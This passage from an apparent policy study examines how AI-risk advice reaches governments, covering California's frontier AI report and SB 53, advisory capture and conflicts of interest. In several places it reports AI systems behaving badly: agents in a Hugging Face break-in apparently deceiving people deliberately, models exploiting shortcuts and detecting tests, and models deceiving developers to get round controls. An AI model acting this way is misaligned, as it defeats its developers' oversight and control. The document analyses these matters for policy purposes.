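A lab's message can depend heavily on who speaks for it, as Stanford HAI shows. Fei-Fei Li, its co-director, urged governments in 2025 to lead with science instead of science fiction. In September 2026, three of its scholars discussed the Hugging Face break-in at an event recorded in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, said that researchers already knew models would exploit shortcuts, but that hundreds of agents working together over a long period was new. The physicist Surya Ganguli expected groups of models to develop properties that single models lack. Rob Reich, a political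 scientist, was most worried by what looked like deliberate deception, and saw "genuine cause for concern" because nobody has a mature science of how such models behave. Li's remark and Reich's are compatible, but a minister who heard only Li would get a different idea of the danger from one who heard only Reich.

### The missing quadrant

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. Prospect called the paper "important, if much less hyped" amid warnings from forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

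Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) as they launched STABL, a non-profit research group. They chart opinion on two axes, which measure how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take bottlenecks, such as regulation and the habits of organisations, that delay its effects.

People who take only AI's power seriously are "technological determinists". They include many heads of AI companies and, according to STABL's founders, some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing down AI as the main way to stay safe. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and want to protect existing institutions from AI. The founders take both seriously and think too few others do. For example, determinists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while their opponents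 answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

On catastrophic risk, they expect AI to keep improving quickly and powerful models to stay widely available, so they don't want governments to rely on making models behave well or keeping them away from dangerous people. They would put resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, at the centre. They are sceptical of forecasts in which AI automates AI research and progress explodes, because in their tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests regularly to see whether this changes.

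A minister advised only by GovAI would probably begin with rules for AI companies, while one advised only by STABL would probably begin with public health and cyber defence. The two groups' priorities overlap, since GovAI planned to start work on resilience in 2026 and STABL's founders still count alignment as a defence. The difference matters most when a government decides what to fund first.

The essay does well on one of the four tests and has gaps on two. Kapoor and colleagues keep the conditions attached, so a reader can see which facts would change their minds. On the strength test, they don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and the chart has no axis for it, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 30% could both belong in STABL's corner. On the spread test, the determinist corner holds people who disagree about a great deal. Paul Christiano, for example, expects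 a high risk of AI takeover but a lower one if governments slow development, so he clearly doesn't think institutions are powerless.

### Why California asked, and whom

Bommasani had also been a lead writer of California's report, which had to serve the whole state government. In 2024 the state's legislators passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have created a board to oversee safety rules for developers of AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of where the technology is heading.

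The same month, Newsom asked three people to help California "develop workable guardrails" for AI, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Li co-directed Stanford HAI, Jennifer Tour Chayes was a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, led the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, so Newsom had chosen at least one adviser who shared his doubts about the bill.

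Twenty-three people led, advised or wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Fourteen were at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at Carnegie, and all worked in a personal capacity. Another 24 people reviewed the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, Narayanan, Anderljung of GovAI and Toner of CSET. Ten of these reviewers were from Berkeley, and none is listed under an AI company's name.

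### What counted as evidence

Bommasani and colleagues took their division of AI risks from the first *International AI Safety Report*. The evidence was already clear for some harms, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, and unclear but growing for others, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The researchers told the governor that some experts thought the less certain harms were decades away and others thought them possible within months. They explained that experts disagree partly because they draw different conclusions from the same abilities, such as skill at scientific reasoning.

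They then argued for a broad definition of evidence. Evidence-based policy in medicine often relies on randomised trials, but they considered the science of AI too immature for that standard. They also counted historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. This standard is much more lenient than the British government's "evidence, not speculation". However, physicists can calculate a bomb's effects from a well-tested theory, while no comparable theory shows whether an AI system will try to escape control.

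They responded to the evidence dilemma by recommending policies that generate evidence. If companies have to disclose their safety practices and report accidents, and employees can speak up safely, legislators don't have to decide beforehand whether the pessimists are right, because the reports should help settle the question. Someone who expects a catastrophe within months could object that such rules would mostly record it rather than prevent it.

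They also recommended judging a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. They cited historical cases, including tobacco and oil companies that had misrepresented what they knew, but said they were not claiming that AI companies had the same motives.

### What outside comment changed

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 with an online form, and more than 60 people and organisations responded. Universities, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the responses. Bommasani and colleagues summarised the comments without naming anyone, but some respondents published their own, including the AI Alliance in *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*.

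Some commenters objected to the comparison with tobacco and oil companies because AI companies volunteer far more about safety than those companies did, but the group kept it. Others disagreed over whether the law should single out models by the computing power used to train them, and the final version was more critical of using computing power alone. The group also considered whistleblowers who are not employees, AI systems that companies use only internally, and the risk that too many trivial incident reports would obscure the serious ones.

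Several commenters thought the draft was behind on current risks, and the group added new evidence. In the final version of 17 June, it wrote that the evidence on weapons and on loss of control had grown even since March. It also reported that some models could detect when someone was testing them, and that the effects were "currently benign".

Two of the new sentences needed another review, although the group had more than 20 authors and was writing about the two subjects that ministers most need to understand. The group wrote that Anthropic had added safeguards because it "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", when the company's reason was that it couldn't rule out that they *were* needed. The group also wrote that OpenAI's o3 model "outperforms 94% of expert virologists", without explaining that this was on a question-and-answer test and not in a laboratory.

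### From the report to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the group's draft report appeared, so not every similarity between the two comes from the group. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

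| Recommendation | What legislators enacted |
|---|---|
| Make developers disclose their safety practices | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
| Have outsiders check companies' claims | Those developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but compulsory audits from 2030 were dropped |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on safety risks, but not for contractors |
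| Require incident reports from developers, invite them from users, and define incidents narrowly at first | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the public may report too |
| Don't rely on computing power alone, and keep thresholds easy to update | The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a state department recommends updates every year |

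The working group's influence is clearest in the law's wording. The text, archived in CSET's AGORA collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with findings that credit the group and repeat several of its principles almost word for word. As the group recommended, officials reviewing the threshold must consider how early a company can tell whether the law applies to it, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

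The incident reporting rules are a good example of how labs' ideas reach policymakers. Bommasani and colleagues, citing CSET researchers, proposed combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and legislators adopted that combination.

Legislators departed from the report's advice on company size. The group had warned against thresholds based on general features of a company, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. Legislators still reserved the heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, partly to spare small ones, but acknowledged in the findings that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks later. The law's plan for a public computing cluster did not come from the report, since the group had considered public funding for computing outside its task.

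To meet opponents' concerns, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' summaries of risks from internal models confidential. The three co-leads chose their words carefully in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), writing that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

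The Hugging Face break-in, six months after SB 53 took effect, showed the problem with the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody has reported that the break-in did. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's agents qualified.

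### One claim, four documents

The claim that AI might escape human control went from Bengio's report to the California group, then to the Assembly committee's staff, and finally into the law. It therefore passes the test of inclusion, and its strength changed little. Bengio's report called the evidence "unclear but growing", and the law refers to a "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks".

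The California group reported opinions ranging from months to decades, and the committee's staff told legislators that the risk of rogue AI was "the subject of considerable disagreement among experts". The final step was the law itself, and its findings don't mention this disagreement. Laws seldom mention disagreement, but later officials will read the findings to learn what legislators believed.

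The conditions held up least well. Besides the two slips over biology, legislators had to define a catastrophe, and they set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The group had not proposed a threshold. An accident that killed 60 people would be terrible, but it isn't what most experts mean when they argue about losing control of AI.

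Someone also has to choose which lab policymakers hear from. In California, Governor Newsom picked three people, they picked the authors and reviewers, and legislators picked among the recommendations. Newsom's choice did not shut out other views, since the reviewers disagreed strongly with one another and the public could comment, but it did determine who led the writing. The report would probably have contained more estimates like Righetti's if he had asked GovAI, and more about resilience if he had asked Narayanan.

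### Objections and replies

Labs have no duty to represent anyone. OPECST has members from every party, while a lab is free to hire only people who share its outlook. Defenders reply that each lab can be one-sided if the labs together are not. That works only if somebody looks at the labs' work as a whole, and it depends on funders, who decide which labs exist. It also leaves out topics that interest no lab.

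Another complaint is that labs present advocacy as scholarship. *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) described a "cacophony" of factions that seldom acknowledge the alternatives to their own view, and raised the concern that lawmakers would miss the motives behind the arguments. Kapoor and colleagues have a good answer, since they state their worldview in four short theses and openly call part of their work advocacy, which lets readers allow for it. The California group's position is more awkward. Its members wrote that they argued neither for nor against any particular law, yet they recommended disclosure rules and whistleblower protections, and legislators passed both within three months. They can fairly answer that the governor had asked for principles and that elected politicians made the choices, but they still did more than report the science.

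Unequal access is the hardest objection to answer. Labs with money and an office near the ministry meet officials whom equally good scholars at small universities elsewhere rarely meet. In November 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, both spoke at an event in GovAI's new London office. Two months earlier GovAI had co-hosted a closed discussion of Britain's AI diplomacy for 10 to 15 experts, under a rule against revealing who said what.

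Defenders of university policy labs point out that company lobbyists have far more access to officials and publish much less of their views. Defenders could also ask officials to publish a list of the labs that brief them. California's group named its authors and reviewers, so readers can see that ten of the 24 reviewers came from Berkeley.

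## Whether money or closeness to power changes what is reported

Every adviser described so far depends on somebody for money or a post, and critics suspect that advice favours whoever provides it. On catastrophic AI risk, critics disagree about the direction of the bias. Some think rich philanthropists have paid to give extinction a place on the agenda that it doesn't deserve, while others think technology companies have used money and contacts to play it down.

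### From captured regulators to captured advisers

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often welcome regulation, because established firms can use the rules to keep prices up and newcomers out. A licence that costs a large company almost nothing may keep a small one out of the market. Later scholars extended this idea, known as regulatory capture, to companies that weaken or prevent rules. Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, covers any process "through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That is broad enough to include a patients' charity winning a new rule on drug safety.

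The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), wanted a stricter standard, because people tend to allege capture whenever they dislike a rule. Carpenter asks the accuser to show three things:

1. what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute;
2. that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
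3. that the industry acted on purpose to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

Two other accounts of capture apply especially well to advisers. The law professor James Kwak wrote about "cultural capture", in which officials adopt an industry's outlook without a bribe or job offer, because they identify with its people, look up to them or know them socially. He was trying to explain why financial regulators had trusted the banks before 2008. Wendy Wagner, also a law professor, described "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than officials can digest. Advisers are supposed to protect ministers from this, but an adviser who relies on companies' own safety tests may leave the companies with the same advantage.

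Advisory capture is a lasting skew in advice towards the interests or outlook of those who fund, staff or host the adviser. Carpenter's steps apply with some changes. The benchmark is easier to set, because an accuser has to establish only what the relevant experts think. The accuser can then use the four tests for distortion to check whether the advice departs from that benchmark. The departure has to favour the funder or host, and the accuser has to connect it to the adviser's tie with them, for instance by showing that the adviser changed position after the money arrived, that the funder blocked or rewarded particular findings, or that similar advisers without the tie describe the same evidence differently. If Kwak is right, the accuser needn't prove intent.

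An adviser may also agree with a funder for good reasons. Signs of this include having held the view before the grant, publishing findings the funder would rather not see, and agreeing with equally qualified people who have no tie to the funder. An adviser who shows all three signs may still have the job because of the view. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues quote a former congressional staffer who said that companies can back "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs".

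Choosing which researchers to fund can skew what officials hear even if every adviser is honest and nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers worry about AI catastrophe and 70 don't. A foundation pays 20 of the worried ones to work on policy full time, and each briefs officials ten times a year. The other 80 also have to teach, and give one briefing each. Officials then hear 210 briefings from worried researchers and 70 from the rest, so a view held by 30% of the field makes up 75% of the advice. If a company instead funded 20 of the unworried researchers to do the same, the worried researchers would give only 11% of the briefings.

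### What researchers have measured

The tobacco industry is the standard example of deliberate influence on science, because lawsuits in the 1990s exposed its internal papers. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), these papers showed that lawyers usually chose which studies the industry's research council would fund. They rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous, but funded research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. Nobody has comparable documents for AI companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim to prove that the companies set out to influence academics.

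The Grey Hoodie Project checked the web pages of 267 tenure-track computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 whose funding could be established, 77 (52%) had received money from these companies. The share was 58% among those who had published on AI ethics or fairness, and when student fellowships and past jobs were also counted, 32 of 33 ethics researchers had a tie. Because the funding of the other 118 professors could not be established, the share for the whole group could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The study did not examine whether funded professors reached different conclusions, and most computer science professors never brief a minister.

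Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, came closer to measuring influence on content. Of the 295 articles on social media they examined in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, 49% had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and scarce in research on how platforms spread it. Someone who reads mostly the first kind of research may conclude that users are the problem. Papers with industry ties also got about twice as much attention on average, including in policy documents. The study can't show that funding caused the difference in topics, since companies may give money and data to researchers who were already studying users.

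About one in three peer-reviewed papers on language technology has a conflict of interest, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which takes no position on whether these conflicts do harm. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), an analysis of about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences, reports that industry-funded work attracts more citations and is more insular in what it cites.

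Evidence from the advisory process is more mixed. Wagner's theory implies that companies would overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 substantial comments that people and organisations sent to US agencies on 40 proposed rules or requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, campaign groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. University comments cited about eight times as much research as business comments. Companies therefore don't seem to be overwhelming regulators through public comments, though they may not need to. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

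In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences US policy. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence through academia in 10. Unlike Stigler, most of the experts feared weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. Most didn't think industry had captured US AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the experts named 14 goals for regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which policies to call captured.

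Birhane, Angius and colleagues are the most alarmed researchers. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they urge policymakers to treat regulatory capture as an emergency. They list 27 ways capture can happen and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, but they state that they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs. News stories about company misconduct can show what methods companies use, but not how often officials resist them.

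Nobody in this literature has compared what tied and untied advisers tell officials about catastrophic AI risk, so people who make accusations about it have had to rely on individual cases.

### Philanthropy and extinction risk

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, the foundation behind CSET, had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. The three senators closest to the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

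The foundation also paid for much of the outside expertise that senators called on. It funded CSET's launch and gave the centre another $42 million in 2021. In spring 2023 it gave RAND, a large think tank, $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's founding director and later joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called the network's picture of the dangers "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licences would protect the companies already in the lead. Politico listed several links between the foundation and those companies. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's staff sat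 on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former head, was married to Anthropic's president.

The foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that it also funds people who don't share its worries about catastrophe, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship didn't select people for their views on long-term risk or send them to particular offices. A 2022 document had said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophes, although it also welcomed "ideological diversity". CSET and RAND said donors had no control over their findings.

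In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published around the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy said openly that it wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI whose impact would be at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's, and it listed its grants to CSET and GovAI. It thought few others in AI governance shared this focus. It was much less sure what governments should do, and wrote that tighter regulation might reduce the danger or increase it.

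Politico's evidence on the fellows' funding and placement is strong, and the network plainly had an outlook. It is harder to show that senators heard too much about extinction risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%, if AI reaches human level. Senators who had heard nothing about extinction would therefore have been poorly briefed too. Critics would need to show that fellows overstated the odds or hid the disagreement among researchers, and Politico's report contains hardly any of what fellows wrote for their senators.

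The best evidence of a problem concerns secrecy. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a proposal for AI licences to allied policy groups, said that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the proposal was unfinished and not a RAND report. Even so, critics of licensing hadn't seen its argument and couldn't respond to it.

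Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which is some evidence that the network didn't serve the companies. California's SB 53 also fits Levine's account better than Raji's because its heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, though it requires disclosure, not licences. The most likely distortion is the one in the example of 100 researchers, where a foundation gives sincere people who share a minority outlook far more time with officials than anyone else has.

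### Companies and reassurance

The opposite charge is that people with ties to industry tell governments too little about catastrophe. French critics made this charge against the AI Commission that advised their government in 2024. Its 15 members included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral; and a Google executive. Most of its recommendations concerned investment, skills, computing power and data. The critics argued that such a group was bound to treat catastrophic risk as a distraction from catching up with the United States.

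Defenders of the commission can point out that a government planning an AI industry needs advice from people who build AI, and that it also included academics and a trade unionist. LeCun's history partly supports them. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and dismissed the danger as firmly in late 2026 as before, so his Meta salary probably wasn't why he held that opinion, though he now runs his own AI company.

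The case of Cédric O, another member, counts more against the defenders' view. As France's digital minister, he had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. Wei and colleagues report that after he helped found Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. The timing test is meant to detect this kind of change, where someone's position shifts after they acquire an interest. But his lobbying concerned regulation and doesn't show what he believed about catastrophe.

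OPECST's rapporteurs were politicians who held no positions at Meta or Mistral, yet eight months later they too played down existential risk and called for a stronger national industry. That suggests the commission's tone owed more to a goal shared by most of the French political class than to its members' employers. Kwak would probably call this cultural capture, and Daniel Andler described something similar when he warned OPECST about a room full of AI's supporters.

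The British case concerns Matt Clifford, an investor who had advised the prime minister on AI. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026), he helped set up the 2023 safety summit and the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and wrote the government's plan for using AI to boost growth. He also chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. On 2 September 2026, Anthropic announced that he would lead its dealings with governments outside North America. He intended to stay at ARIA, which buys Anthropic's technology.

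Two days later, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how officials had assessed it, what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict was too serious to be handled by recusal (staying out of certain decisions). In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) complained that British start-ups would now be competing with a lobbyist who was meant to be their champion.

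The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied that officials had learned of the job on 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would keep ARIA's information from it. ARIA and Anthropic said he had taken no part in the commercial talks between them. Clifford decided on 6 September to give up the chair, writing that he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* quotes him as saying he took the job because decisions about AI "shouldn't be made by any one actor" and Anthropic takes this seriously. Nobody has accused him of doing anything improper.

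The case is poor evidence that money or closeness to power leads advisers to under-report risks. Onwurah asked about ARIA's independence and didn't suggest that Clifford had weakened any warning. Few people did more than Clifford to put catastrophic risk before the British government, and Anthropic warns about it more than most of its rivals do. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy made a more relevant argument to the *Guardian*, that someone who takes detailed knowledge of government policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution.

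Anthropic has been accused both of benefiting from alarm about AI and of lobbying that governments should resist. Meta employed the best-known sceptic while Anthropic was warning of disaster, so an adviser's tie to industry doesn't show which way their advice will lean. A minister needs to know which company the adviser is tied to and what it wants from the rule under discussion. Angela McLean's office was right to warn in 2023 that commercial interests might influence experts who expected general AI soon, but the same caution applies to experts whose employers would rather sell AI without new safety rules.

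### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Raji's complaint assumes that attention to extinction takes attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* made the same assumption, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* questions one supposed mechanism, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, which may then have caused more people to worry.

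Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect on individuals in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

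As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If these headlines crowded out other worries, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen, but in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. One result in the second experiment supported the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline significant after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

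This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses, but it is weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate both kinds of danger highly, but a committee that spends its only free afternoon on rogue AI can't spend it on facial recognition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, told Politico that Congress gives technology very little time, and asked, "And if you only have one shot, what do you do?" *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also separates the effect on people's concerns from the effect on agendas, funding and regulators' attention, which it treats as an open question.

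Someone could test his version by counting hearings, parliamentary questions and grants on bias and privacy before and after 2023. If he is right, their numbers should have fallen, or grown more slowly than those on comparable subjects. Until someone does, the clearest admission of crowding out is Corinne Narassiguin's, at OPECST's 2026 hearing, that shorter-term risks had displaced existential ones.

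### Safeguards against capture

Most proposals for protecting advice borrow from medicine or financial regulation, and researchers have tested few of them on scientific advisers.

| Safeguard | Evidence behind it | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | Studied directly, and weak when voluntary | All three designs, above all university labs |
| Recusal | One recent case, in which it failed to satisfy parliament | Chief scientific advisers and heads of public bodies |
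| Mixed funding | Indirect, from the history of the US Office of Technology Assessment | University labs |
| Fixed terms | An argument about incentives | Chief scientific advisers |
| Cooling-off periods | Good evidence of the problem, little on the remedy | Chief scientific advisers, their staff, and fellows in legislators' offices |
| Published dissent | Single examples | Parliamentary offices and large panels |

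Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of the social media papers had industry ties, but a reader could identify them in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had industry ties. A third of the papers with academic editors had an editor with industry ties, and none of the published articles disclosed this. These were leading journals with written disclosure rules, so a policy lab that only asks its staff to declare their interests is unlikely to do better.

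Accurate disclosure can also backfire. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were high. When the advisers disclosed this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore prefer to cut ties with industry as far as possible. That would be difficult in AI because academics often need companies' models and computers.

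Disclosure also has to name the original donor. The study by Wei and colleagues came out of a RAND centre, and they thank unnamed "RAND supporters" for funding it. They covered only corporate influence, noting that other interests also shape policy. That was a reasonable choice for one paper, and nothing suggests that a donor made it, but a reader who remembers Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND can't check whether one did.

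In August 2026 British officials, who had known about ARIA chair Matt Clifford's job for a month, concluded that recusal would be enough. The arrangement lasted four days after the public found out. Outside scrutiny ended an arrangement that an internal review had allowed, which is a point in favour of publishing conflict assessments before an appointment takes effect. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, asked the government to publish them. McDonald set stricter terms for Clifford's last two months, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and a fortnightly report to the department, and asked officials to look at stronger rules.

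**Mixed funding.** A lab with five equal donors can lose one and keep most of its funding. CSET could not have lost Open Philanthropy so easily in its early years. The closest thing to evidence that mixed funding protects independence is the neutrality of the Office of Technology Assessment, which answered to rival committees. But several donors may share an outlook, and even a minority donor may influence what a lab reports. Abdalla and Abdalla observe that Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry, has said little about the ethics of its sponsors, though they accept that the money may not be the reason.

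An adviser with a fixed term who cannot be dismissed early has less reason to please ministers, but still needs another job when the term ends. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, so the prospect of a job can affect decisions well before anyone changes employer. A cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work or lobby for companies they dealt with, weakens that incentive by delaying the reward.

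Longer bans make it harder for governments to recruit people who understand AI, because many of them want to return to industry. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described a more basic problem, which is that ethics offices often don't know the AI industry well enough to recognise a conflict. Byrne asked whether the government would review its rules on moves from senior policy posts to large technology companies. Britain's chief scientific adviser would be an obvious person to include in such a review.

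Cooling-off rules could also cover the fellows. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that congressional fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Applied strictly, his rule would have removed most of the Horizon fellows from AI legislation, and those offices would have lost much of their technical knowledge. The network's critics and supporters agreed that it had grown because Congress employed so few experts of its own. Paying for permanent staff would address that shortage, and Wei and colleagues recommend building up expertise in government for the same reason.

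Publishing dissent is a safeguard against funders and employers, who can influence an adviser without leaving a trace. It is harder to influence every member of a group, and a written objection shows outsiders what to examine. Daniel Salmon's objection in OPECST's minutes is an example, though it didn't change the recommendation. The safeguard needs members who disagree, so it would have done little for the French AI Commission unless the government had appointed someone worried about catastrophe. It does nothing when a chief scientific adviser briefs a minister alone, unless officials also record the advice and eventually publish it.

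## One agreed view, or a report of the disagreement

When advisers publish dissent, ministers can check the advice against it, but they can also pick the view that suits them. A minister who does not want to pay for safeguards can quote Yann LeCun, and one who wants emergency powers can quote Paul Christiano. Assessment panels partly address this problem by having many scientists agree on one text that governments all work from. Chief scientific advisers, parliamentary offices and university labs rely on these texts too, so when a panel smooths over a disagreement, most of the advice that follows will omit it.

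### The case for one voice

Defenders of consensus argue that politicians can exploit disagreement. In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming, because voters would change their views if they came to believe the science was settled. A joint statement makes this tactic harder, since anyone who quotes a lone dissenter has to explain why the rest of the panel thought differently.

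A joint text also spares ministers from having to settle scientific disputes themselves. A health minister has no good way of telling whether Geoffrey Hinton or Michael I. Jordan is right about how close engineers are to copying the brain. And scientists who have to agree on a sentence must first find out why they disagree, which sometimes resolves the dispute. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 30% this century and someone who puts it at 1% in the next five years may hold the same opinion, because their estimates cover different periods.

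The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first and reached agreement only through sustained effort. Governments drew on the IPCC's assessments when they negotiated the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Once governments have endorsed an assessment's summary, their negotiators aren't supposed to reopen its contents in the UN climate talks.

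### The case for showing the split

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, made the opposite case in "Keep it complex", a 2010 article in *Nature*. He thought advisers were under constant pressure to turn every kind of ignorance into a risk figure, and he separated four situations that call for different advice:

- *Risk*: people know what could happen and how likely each outcome is.
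- *Uncertainty*: they know what could happen but have no trustworthy odds.
- *Ambiguity*: they disagree about how to describe the outcomes, or which ones matter.
- *Ignorance*: what happens may be something nobody thought of.

AI takeover involves at least uncertainty. The dispute over whether OpenAI's agents misbehaved in July 2026 or only did what people had asked is a case of ambiguity.

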